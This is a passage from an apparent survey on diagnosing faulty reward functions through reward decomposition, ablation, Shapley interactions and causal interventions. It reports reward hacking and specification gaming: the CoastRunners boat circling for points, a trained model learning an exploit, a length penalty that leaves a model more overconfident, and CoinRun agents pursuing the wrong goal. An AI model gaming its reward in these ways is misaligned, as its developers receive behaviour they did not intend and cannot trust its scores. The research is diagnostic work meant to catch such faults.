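Over ten lander runs, the landing reward had little influence early in training, while the crash penalty's influence started high and then declined. The shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout, which MacGlashan and colleagues regard as possible overreliance. This agrees with the earlier study, though both used the same simulator. Several other terms never had much influence. A designer could consider dropping them, or check whether any that were meant to matter have too small a weight.

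### How designers used the parts

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross obstacles, with reward terms for forward progress, falling, effort and keeping its head steady. Early in training, the robot stood still. The penalty for falling had more influence than the forward-progress term, whose component was close to zero. An untrained robot falls far more often than it walks, so it learned to avoid falling before it learned that walking earned reward. This is a problem of exploration, since the same reward eventually produced good walkers.

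The researchers started the falling penalty at a weight of 0.01 and raised it close to 1 over about a million training steps. Across ten runs, this significantly increased forward progress in the first 200,000 steps. The final reward function was almost the same as the original, so the component values had helped to find an optimisation problem. Someone who only read the reward code might have blamed a badly chosen penalty instead.

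Comparing each component's predictions with the rewards that followed revealed a different fault in the lander. Most predictions matched, but the one for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before it gives that reward, and the program's observations don't change during the wait, so the program couldn't predict how soon the reward would arrive. Changing the reward would not have supplied the missing information, but adding a timer to the observations cut the typical prediction error over the last 25 steps from 5.61 to 1.05.

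Learning several values is harder than learning one. A straightforward version of the method did worse than ordinary training, and MacGlashan and colleagues needed two changes to match ordinary training across eight tasks. One change, which balances conflicting updates from different reward terms, made training much slower. On the obstacle course, ordinary training ran at 174 steps per second, decomposition without the balancing at 142, and decomposition with it at 26.

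### What non-experts learned from the bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether component values help people to understand a policy. They recruited 124 participants, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched a trained program play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four areas. The researchers compared four displays:

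- the game alone
- the game with saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affect the program's estimates
- the game with bars showing the values of six reward terms for each action
- the game with both maps and bars

At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the program's choice before seeing the choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the program made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct concepts. People who saw both bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw the game alone (F = 8.369, p = 0.005), but people who saw only one of the two did not. Across all groups, people who saw bars scored higher than those who didn't (F = 6.454, p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (F = 3.001, p = 0.086).

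The bars didn't make people better at predicting the program over time. At three decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Too much information seems to have been part of the problem, since the group with both explanations timed out 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, described a "paranoia" in the program's estimates, but most people who saw the bars missed it. After training, the program attacked its own side only when it had no alternative, yet the components for damage to friendly units were often strongly negative even for attacks on enemies. The program had learned with Sarsa, so its estimates reflected the random attacks on friendly units that it made while exploring. The study didn't test whether the bars help people find the faulty term behind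 a failure, which is a different task from finding an error in a competent program. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), later researchers have often combined component values with other forms of explanation.

### Splitting by time and writing the split automatically

A component value adds up rewards from many future steps, so it doesn't show when they will arrive. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, divide the value by time as well:

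Q(s, a) = Σ_h Σ_c γʰ w_c R_{h,c}(s, a)

where R_{h,c} is the average amount of term c that the policy receives h steps after the action. Their example is a taxi that earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for the drop-off, pays 1 per move, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and traffic blocks one move in ten.

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi goes straight for the passenger and usually completes the drop-off after 9 or 10 steps. The split shows a possible −100 at around step 10, because traffic might use up the spare fuel. With 9 units, the taxi usually refuels first and reaches the passenger at about step 18 or later. A designer who thinks skipping the refuel at 10 units is too risky can see from the split that they could consider raising the failure penalty.

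The taxi problem is small enough to calculate exact answers to compare estimates against. Ruggeri and colleagues estimated the probability of events such as refuelling at each future step, with mean squared errors below 0.001. The largest single errors were much worse for actions that the policy doesn't take, reaching 0.78 on average for one type of event, compared with at most 0.28 for actions it does take. These errors matter because explaining a choice requires estimates for both the chosen and rejected actions.

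Many programs return only the total reward, so someone has to rewrite the code to expose the terms. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a language model to do this. It reads the reward code, identifies the separate aims and writes a version that returns a term for each one. If the new code fails to run or doesn't match the request, other language-model agents send it back with advice. Kim and colleagues then simulate what follows an action and plot each term over time. This avoids retraining the policy, but it needs a simulator.

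Kim and colleagues tested the system on a controller that keeps the water in two of four connected tanks at target levels. The reward penalises the squared error in each level and abrupt changes to the pumps. In the plots, the controller first reduced the error in one tank and then in both. With its best setup, the system chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5 percent of test questions, but the researchers don't report how often it split rewards correctly. An engineer can check that the new terms add up to the old reward at every recorded step, but very different splits can pass that check, because moving part of one term into another leaves the total unchanged. Such a move still changes the gaps for both terms.

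### Language models without a critic

The critic in PPO training was typically a copy of the language model with a single output, as *Le Critique* (2026) describes. A critic can also have one output per reward term. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) tried this with image generators and found that separate outputs gave better results than a shared one on all three rewards, though its aim was to improve training rather than to diagnose failures. GRPO has no critic, so there is no learned value to split.

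For complete answers, the split doesn't need one. If reward arrives only at the end, the whole answer can count as a single action, and its component values are just its scores on each term. GRPO's advantage then divides exactly:

A_i = Σ_c w_c (r_{i,c} − group mean of r_c) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the total reward in the group. Suppose a model writes four answers and earns 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short:

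| Answer | Advantage from correctness | Advantage from length | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | +1.73 | −1.15 | +0.58 |
| Wrong and short (two answers) | −0.58 | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Wrong and long | −0.58 | −1.15 | −1.73 |

The table shows that the length term causes training to reinforce each wrong short answer as strongly as the correct long one. An investigator can make this calculation from old logs if the logs list each reward term separately. OpenAI has compared reward signals on paired outputs in a similar way. The calculation applies only to whole answers, so it can't show which sentence or word produced the reward.

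In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object to giving such different answers the same advantage, and instead normalise each reward term within the group before adding the results. In the example, the correct long answer would get +0.73 and each wrong short one +0.42, before a final rescaling across the batch. *LightningRL* (2026) uses the same kind of normalisation and reports fewer near-ties between answers in a group.

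Normalising each term separately doesn't always preserve the distinction between answers that have the same total but different scores on each term. If three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one term and 0, 0 and 1 on another, the normalised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and all three advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues give this example but state that their method produces nonzero advantages. *BalCapRL* (2026) makes the weaker, correct claim that equal totals don't generally lead to equal advantages.

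Plotting the terms separately still helped Liu and colleagues see what was happening during training. They rewarded DeepSeek-R1-1.5B for solving maths problems correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Under GRPO, correctness began falling again after about 400 steps. The longest answers also grew sharply at that point, but the average length score stayed almost perfect, so even a separate plot can hide a change if it shows only the average. Adding more terms also means more to monitor, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added shaping term gives the policy something else to exploit.

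A reward model that returns a single learned score has no separate terms to log. *reward-lens* (2026) can divide the score exactly among the layers of the network that produced it, but a layer isn't an aim such as accuracy or politeness. It describes this kind of attribution as "purely observational", since the effect of changing a component may not match the share of the score attributed to it. *IR³* (2026) instead estimates the reward implied by a trained model's behaviour and separates it into a clean part and a hacking part, which further training can penalise. Both parts are inferred, and many different rewards could explain the same behaviour.

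### Wrong estimates and missing terms

Component values can be wrong even when their total looks reasonable. Checking the sign of each penalty's value is an easy way to catch errors that the total can hide. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for lander terms that can only subtract points, in the version where each component used the action with the highest value for that component. They traced the error to Adam, a common training algorithm, which produced small positive values early on that bootstrapping then amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues also saw the crash component drift above zero. Forcing it to stay negative made the predictions easier to interpret but didn't improve the policy.

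The decomposition has no component for a concern that the reward omits, so it can look complete while the policy does harm that the reward doesn't measure. In the robot example, if the fast step also damages the floor and the reward has no term for that, the table of gaps stays exactly the same. Someone who suspects this omission can measure floor damage and learn its future value with a weight of zero. This would show which actions damage the floor without changing the policy's objective, but it only works for omissions that someone already suspects. Ruggeri and colleagues use the same mathematics to predict events that need not be part of the reward.

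### Why the values don't predict retraining

Even accurate component values describe only what happens if the current policy continues. Suppose one of Jueng's diving programs is in the last cell before a pit worth +5, and that if it stepped away, it would turn back and dive into the same pit. Diving at once is worth 5. Stepping away is worth 0.95² × 5 = 4.51 from the pit, minus 0.20 in move penalties. The goal contributes nothing to either value because this policy never reaches it, although walking to the goal from that cell would be worth 7.77.

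With a pit reward of +20, diving is worth 20, stepping away is worth 18.05 minus 0.20, and the goal again contributes zero. In both cases the pit term accounts for most of the gap, but the +5 program fails because of poor exploration and the +20 program fails because its reward makes diving optimal. Decomposition correctly identifies the term that favours diving now, but it can't distinguish these two causes.

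Removing the pit term from these values also gives a misleading forecast. Diving would then be worth 0 and stepping away −0.20, so the current values would still favour diving, but the best policy under the edited reward is to walk to the goal.

The same problem arises when a term's weight changes. For a fixed policy, halving a term's weight halves its contribution to every gap. When Liu and colleagues retrained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the weight on length reduced from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of answers over the limit on AIME, a mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The length goal was so much easier than correctness that the model still learned to meet it at half the weight. The share clearly rose only when the weight was reduced to 0.25. Predicting how a policy will behave when a term is removed or given less weight requires reward ablation, in which the designer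 changes the term and retrains the policy.

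## Changing one reward term and training again

In a reward ablation, researchers add or remove a term, or change a term's weight, then compare the policies trained with and without the change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an ablation as a controlled experiment because one component changes while the rest stay fixed. It distinguishes ablation from sensitivity analysis, which varies a setting such as a reward weight.

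### Tests for exploitation and omission

To test for exploitation, the investigator removes the term that rewards the bad behaviour. If a model pads its answers and the reward includes a length bonus, training without the bonus should produce less padding. To test for omission, the investigator adds a term that penalises the harm. A box-moving robot that breaks vases should break fewer once each breakage lowers its reward. If it breaks just as many under a large penalty, the missing term probably wasn't the only fault. The vases may be outside the camera's view, or training may not have found a route that avoids them.

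Both tests also need a measure of the intended goal. Without points for hitting targets, the CoastRunners boat would stop circling, but it would have almost nothing left to learn from. When a policy needs a term to learn the task but also exploits it, correcting the term is more informative than deleting it. Luo and colleagues corrected the reward for the drawer-opening robot by keeping Robometer's score but moving the other objects back before scoring.

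Comparing the old and new rewards requires using the same data, starting model, algorithm and training length for both, and running each with several random seeds. In *Steering RL Training*, only one of three runs with the same reward learned the exploit. If each run has a one-in-three chance of learning it, there is a 30 percent chance that none of three runs will, and a 4 percent chance that none of eight will. Some experiments also include runs with random rewards to measure how much training changes behaviour regardless of the reward.

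Removing one reward term can strengthen the others. To compute advantages, GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each group of answers and divides by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. If two terms vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 1.41, so each term contributes advantages with a typical size of 0.71. Removing one term raises the other's contribution to 1, an increase of 41 percent. A change in behaviour could then come from the missing term or from the greater weight on the remaining one. Dividing by the standard deviation of the original two-term reward in both sets of runs would avoid this problem.

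A negative result can also mislead, because poor exploration can hide the effect of a reward change. This happened in Jueng's grid, where repeating the ablation with more exploration would have shown that the pit reward mattered.

### Terms that matter only together

Researchers usually remove terms one at a time, which can mislead when the terms interact. Suppose a reward has two side terms, A and B, and they measure how often the policy shows some bad behaviour after training with each combination. The table gives two invented cases.

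| | Both terms needed | Either term enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with neither term | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rate with A only | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rate with B only | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rate with both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fall when one term is removed from the full reward | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rise when one term is added to the bare reward | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Shapley value of each term | 0.275 | 0.275 |

In the first case, removing either term lowers the rate by 0.50. Crediting each term with 0.50 gives a total of 1.00, although the two terms together raised the rate by only 0.55. In the second case, removing either term changes nothing, so an investigator who tried each removal once would wrongly clear both. The interaction measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects:

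interaction = rate with both − rate with A only − rate with B only + rate with neither

It is +0.45 in the first case and −0.55 in the second.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the total effect without counting any of it twice. It averages the change a term makes over every order in which the terms could join the reward. In the first case, A adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, for an average of 0.275. With n terms, *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general formula as

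φ_i = Σ_K [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(K with i) − v(K) ]

where K runs over all the sets of terms that leave out term i, |K| is the number of terms in K, and v(K) is here the rate after training on those terms. It is the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable terms get equal shares, a term that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two measures are the sums of the separate shares.

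These properties make the Shapley value a fair way to divide credit, but it is a poor guide to fixing a policy. Each term has a Shapley value of 0.275 in both columns of the table, yet removing one term almost fixes the first policy and doesn't help the second. To choose a fix, an engineer needs the four separate rates, or at least the interaction between the terms.

*CO-GRAFT* (2026) shows how large the difference can be in a real system. It measures all 16 combinations of four roles in a search agent, which are not reward terms, but the arithmetic is the same. With Llama-3.2-3B as the base model, adding the reasoning role alone raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, but the role's Shapley value was 10.3. Of that, 5.7 points came from its interactions with single other roles and 4.5 from interactions among three or four roles. With Qwen2.5-3B, adding reasoning alone raised accuracy by 18.8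 points, close to its Shapley value of 20.6.

Testing every combination of n reward terms requires 2ⁿ versions of the reward. With five terms and four seeds per version, that is 128 training runs, compared with 24 for the full reward and its five single removals. Estimating an interaction between two terms as precisely as the effect of removing one term also takes about twice as many runs per version, because the interaction is calculated from four noisy rates rather than two.

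Small factorial experiments are practical. *SAVOIR* (2026), which trains models for social conversation, tests two changes to how the reward assigns value and credit to each utterance. One change alone improved the goal score by 3.1 percent, and the other alone improved it by 4.2 percent. Together they improved it by 7.5 percent, close to the sum of their separate gains.

Removing several reward terms at once can show that they matter as a group, but not which one is responsible. Verma trained a tool-using model on an answer-accuracy score plus several auxiliary terms. When Verma removed all the auxiliary terms, the model collapsed into making constant tool calls, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The auxiliary terms were therefore preventing a failure, even though the accuracy score alone was closer to the actual goal. Not all the runs that removed a single term had finished when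 Verma wrote up the results. In another run, Verma used a plain sum instead of a rule that tied the auxiliary rewards to correctness. That run didn't collapse but did worse, so the way a reward combines its terms can matter too.

### Side effects of a single change

An ablation can improve one measure and worsen another. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) retrained Qwen3-4B on tool-use tasks with each of five reward terms set to zero in turn. Removing the term for correct tool arguments lowered the score on one benchmark, τ²-bench, by 4.2 points but raised it on another, BFCL Multi-Turn. The paper's suggested explanation is that the model made calls more aggressively once poor arguments no longer lowered its reward. Someone who ran only BFCL Multi-Turn might have concluded that the term was harmful.

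The efficiency term normally adapts its target number of calls to each task. Replacing this with a fixed target lowered the BFCL Multi-Turn score by 6.6 points, the largest effect of any change. Removing the term for correct tool names lowered it by 6.0 points. A term can therefore matter mainly because of a detail in its design.

*TRACE* (2026) added a reward term when training agents to find which slice of a dataset is driving an effect. The original reward gave partial credit, and the new term gave a bonus only for a complete answer. The table shows the share of test episodes with a completely correct answer.

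| Training | All episodes | One-dimensional slice | Two-dimensional slice | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 0.637 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Then partial-credit reward | 0.596 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Then partial credit and bonus | 0.757 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Partial credit and bonus, no supervised stage | 0.434 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Under the partial-credit reward, the agent never gave a complete answer on two-dimensional slices. Adding a bonus for complete answers fixed much of this, but performance fell from 0.64 to 0.49 on episodes with no signal, perhaps because the bonus encourages the agent to name a slice when there is nothing to find. The starting model mattered even more than the bonus. Adding the bonus raised the overall score by 0.161, while skipping the supervised stage lowered it by 0.323 under the same reward.

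### A length penalty and overconfidence

Reward models often favour long answers, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) asked whether this penalty removes the pressure to exploit the reward or shifts it to another of the reward model's biases.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO, using a reward model with 8 billion parameters and the reward

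R = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

At λ = 8, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.72 points. The experiment used four random seeds for each of three values of λ, including zero. The runs at zero are the control, because they include everything except the length penalty. The table gives averages, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
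|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and the model also gave a probability that each answer was right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test. The penalty shortened answers as intended, and judged by MMLU alone, it would have seemed harmless. But with the strongest penalty, the model answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly while stating more confidence. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, and the AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. The model's tendency to abandon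 correct answers when a user objected did not change significantly.

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at about their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The reason is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation moved from length to expressed confidence. Other researchers have found that reward models score confident answers more highly, and hedging takes extra words, so dropping it also reduces the penalty. But Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence in the trained policy's answers. They also did not measure refusals.

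Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and the fall in accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that increase. The penalty may therefore have removed something the model needed to answer well, with the higher confidence as a smaller side effect. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

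A length penalty can leave a different fault in another setting. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and colleagues (2025), who used the same form of penalty with PPO, another reward model and three other language models. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that the models were too cautious and refused too often. Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and did not compare the refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

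### Telling a removed bias from a relocated one

Lamparth and colleagues sort the results of such a repair by whether the true reward rose and whether any other spurious feature changed in the retrained policy's answers. A spurious feature is a property, such as confident wording, that doesn't itself make an answer better.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
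|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effective change | Neutral bias substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and class the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution. Another label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies when the outcome depends on which data the developers used to design the correction. For example, a correction fitted to human preferences may work differently from one fitted to a language-model judge's preferences.

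Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. The first theorem shows that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developers know the true reward of every answer in the set.

The proof uses a small model. Suppose the written reward is length + confidence + quality, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction deletes length. In the audit set, the three features are uncorrelated. In the answers that a starting policy produces, however, they may be correlated. When training includes a KL penalty of strength β, deleting the length term changes the average of any other feature by

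change = −(its covariance with length in the starting policy's answers) / β

Rewarding length also increases whatever tends to accompany length, and deleting the length term removes that effect. In the next table, β and every variance are 1, and the four starting policies have the same audit set, rewards and correction.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
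|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit is the same in all four rows, so all its scores are identical. The outcome depends entirely on the policy developers train with the corrected reward.

In the middle two rows, the published proof has a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, so removing the length term lowers confidence. Lamparth and colleagues still count this as redirection, because their definition includes any change in another spurious feature, even an improvement. An investigator using that definition could say that a policy had substituted one bias for another when both had shrunk. The table reverses the sign of the correlation so that confidence rises, as "substitution" suggests,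 and the proof works just as well.

The second theorem is more encouraging because it shows that developers can identify the outcome by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then measuring the true reward and all the other spurious features in both policies' answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, developers have only a proxy for the true reward and a limited list of features, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

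Audit scores can still be useful despite the first theorem, which requires the audit set to differ from the starting policy's own answers. If developers draw the audit set from the starting policy and know β, they can estimate the outcome by giving more weight to answers the new reward favours. This works poorly when the trained policy concentrates on answers the starting policy rarely gives. Audit scores also predict results to some extent. In experiments by Wen and colleagues (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues discuss, reward-model accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results after PPO and 0.75 with those under best-of-n selection.

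### Retests of published repairs

Best-of-n selection can test a change to the reward with less compute than retraining. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt, then selected the answer that each of five reward models scored highest, before and after a length correction. One correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), estimates how reward varies with length across the whole dataset and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

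That figure pools answers to different prompts, but selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, a mild preference for longer answers (+0.065) became a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.138). Compared with the original selections, the corrected selections won significantly less than half the time for two reward models and significantly more than half the time for two others. All win rates were within two points of 50 percent. On GSM8K, accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

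A second correction, which some of the same researchers had developed, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. It brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero in all five reward models on AlpacaEval, and for four of them the selected answers won more often. For the fifth, the win rate was 46.2 percent, lower than any result from the first correction. The tests did not measure confidence or other biases in the selected answers, so they can't distinguish overcorrection from substitution.

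Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in reward models and preference training. None reported enough evidence to establish that its mitigation worked. Five showed a loss of true reward in at least one setting, two of them only in the retests described above. Twelve others reported an improvement in the trained or selected answers but did not track enough other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the effect on the true reward. The lack of evidence doesn't mean that the methods failed, and some of the 12 may well have succeeded.

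For new corrections, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing at least two starting policies from different model families. They also recommend reporting the scale of the reward, because halving it has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β. If true reward falls, developers can try subtracting only part of the bias. If a partial correction improves true reward, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried useful information about quality.

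The GRPO experiment is limited to one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The outcome labels compare averages, so they miss a change that makes some answers more confident and others less so. The scheme also requires each feature to be classed as spurious or relevant, although a longer answer can contain both padding and useful detail.

Links between features can depend on how researchers measure the features. One analysis covered 14,375 answers to people who described a conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. After adjustment for model and prompt, answers that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. When researchers classed the models by a separate yes-or-no verdict, they found no reliable link with length. The conference abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution* said the link reversed direction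 between measures, a stronger claim than the full analysis supports.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

The result of an ablation may also hold only for the algorithm that produced it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues compared thousands of rewards for a small grid game in which the program must try to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

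Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning programs on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the programs stayed fed during training. They then changed one setting, ranked the rewards again, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a τ of 0.07, so only about 54 percent of pairs of rewards kept their order. Changing the learning rate gave a τ of 0.11. For 107 rewards written by human experts, τ between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

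An ablation compares two rewards, so its result can reverse if their ranking does. Booth and colleagues did not test this by removing single terms, and their warning about ablations concerns parts of an algorithm. If designers tune a reward with a component of the algorithm in place, removing that component may hurt performance simply because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. Similarly, a reward term may look essential only because designers tuned the other terms and the learning rate around it. Some of the low correlation instead arises because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did in Jueng's grid.

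Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design a reward for this game. Only 47 percent submitted a reward whose best policy was correct for every placement of the food and water. A common mistake was to rate how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made the best policy to stay at the water and drink forever.

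Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted it, meaning that a reward they had tried and rejected did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold was low, at an average of four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode, but some differences were very large. With one algorithm, a participant's rejected reward scored 138,092 over all of training and the submitted one scored 1,031. These results come from a single game with an exact measure of success, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may differ.

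Repeating an ablation with another algorithm requires a full description of the original experiment. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers and found only one that thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) later proposed checking a reward by comparing its ranking of different patterns of behaviour with a person's ranking. The comparison doesn't depend on a learning algorithm, so designers can't overfit the reward to one. However, it can mislead them if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they want. It also can't replace retraining, because a reward that ranks behaviour correctly may still be too hard to learn from.

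## Changing the conditions while the policy stays fixed

Investigators can freeze a trained policy, change one feature of its environment, and see whether its behaviour changes too. Retraining with an edited reward gives only indirect evidence of what the original policy was responding to, because it produces a new policy. Exploration can't distort the frozen-policy comparison as it can an ablation, because no learning happens between the two conditions. The result applies only to that policy, though, and another one trained in the same way may respond differently.

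In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) illustrate the design with a T-shaped maze that has a reward pill at the end of one arm. They trained agent A only in mazes where the pill was on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like A's, both agents reached the pill about 99 percent of the time, so watching them there couldn't show whether A was following the pill or the floor.

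The researchers then moved the pill at random and kept the floor the same. Agent B still reached the pill 99.6 percent of the time, but agent A reached it only about half the time. When they changed the floor instead, A's choice followed the floor about 99 percent of the time, while B's choice was unrelated to the floor.

Causal analysis has a notation for the difference between watching and intervening. For agent A,

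P(goes left | pill on left) = 0.996

P(goes left | do(pill on left)) = 0.536

The "do" means that the experimenters put the pill there themselves, which breaks its usual link with the floor. They can work out the result from A's behaviour on each floor f:

P(goes left | do(pill on left)) = Σ_f P(goes left | floor f, pill on left) × P(f)

A goes left almost always on one floor and almost never on the other. Each floor occurs half the time, so the sum is close to 0.5.

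### Choosing an intervention

The method has four steps:

1. Put the trained policy in a simulator and try out changes, to get ideas about what drives it.
2. Write down rival causal models, each stating which variables influence which.
3. Find an intervention for which the models predict different results.
4. Run it, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model.

The third step matters most when the rival models fit every observation equally well. In one of Déletang and colleagues' examples, a blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. The leader chooses at random, and the other agent tries to match the leader's step but acts at random 10 percent of the time. Neither the timing nor the pattern of their steps shows who leads, so the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5 however long an analyst watches.

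Suppose the analyst forces red to step left. If blue is the leader, the push has no effect on it, and it goes right half the time. If blue is the imitator, it should follow red and go right only about 10 percent of the time. With equal starting probabilities, seeing blue go right gives

P(blue leads) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83

and seeing it go left gives

P(blue leads) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36

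Déletang and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 1,000 simulated runs and got 0.823 and 0.361. (If half of the imitator's random steps matched the leader's by chance, it would differ from the leader only 5 percent of the time, but the published figures fit a rate of about 10 percent.) One mismatch is fairly strong evidence that blue leads. A match is only weak evidence for red, so it would take five in a row to make red 95 percent likely to be the leader.

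Observation alone can also make an important cause look irrelevant. Another agent had to reach a reward behind a door that was sometimes closed and needed a key. The agent left the key behind only when the door was already open, so it got the reward about as often without the key (98.9 percent of episodes) as with it (97.4 percent). When the experimenters prevented it from taking the key, its success rate fell to 49.7 percent.

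Sometimes an investigator has a record of what a system did but can't run it again. Déletang and colleagues handle this case by using evidence from similar systems. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, then considered a single record of an unknown agent taking a red pill in a room whose left gate was open. They estimated a 99.2 percent probability that it would also have chosen red with the right gate open. This estimate assumes that the unknown agent is like one of the two they trained.

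The method's weakness is that someone has to think of the right explanation. In the T-shaped maze the floor is easy to notice, but a real environment has thousands of features that might accompany the reward. Déletang and colleagues describe the work as very labour-intensive and don't know how to automate it.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known use of this design is an experiment with CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored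 it and ran to the end of the level.

This result rules out two of the usual explanations, a faulty reward and lost skill. The agents were rewarded for getting the coin, which is what the designers wanted, and they lost reward by running past it. A policy that exploits its reward instead gains reward through unwanted behavior, like the CoastRunners boat, which outscored human players. The agents also kept their skills, since they still jumped over obstacles, dodged enemies and reached the end, but they used those skills to pursue something other than the coin.

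The argument relies on knowing the reward. If the designers had carelessly rewarded the agents for reaching the end of the level, the agents would have behaved in the same way, but the fault would have been in the reward. Theory shows that behaviour in the training levels can't reveal which of the two rewards was used, so an investigator has to read the code.

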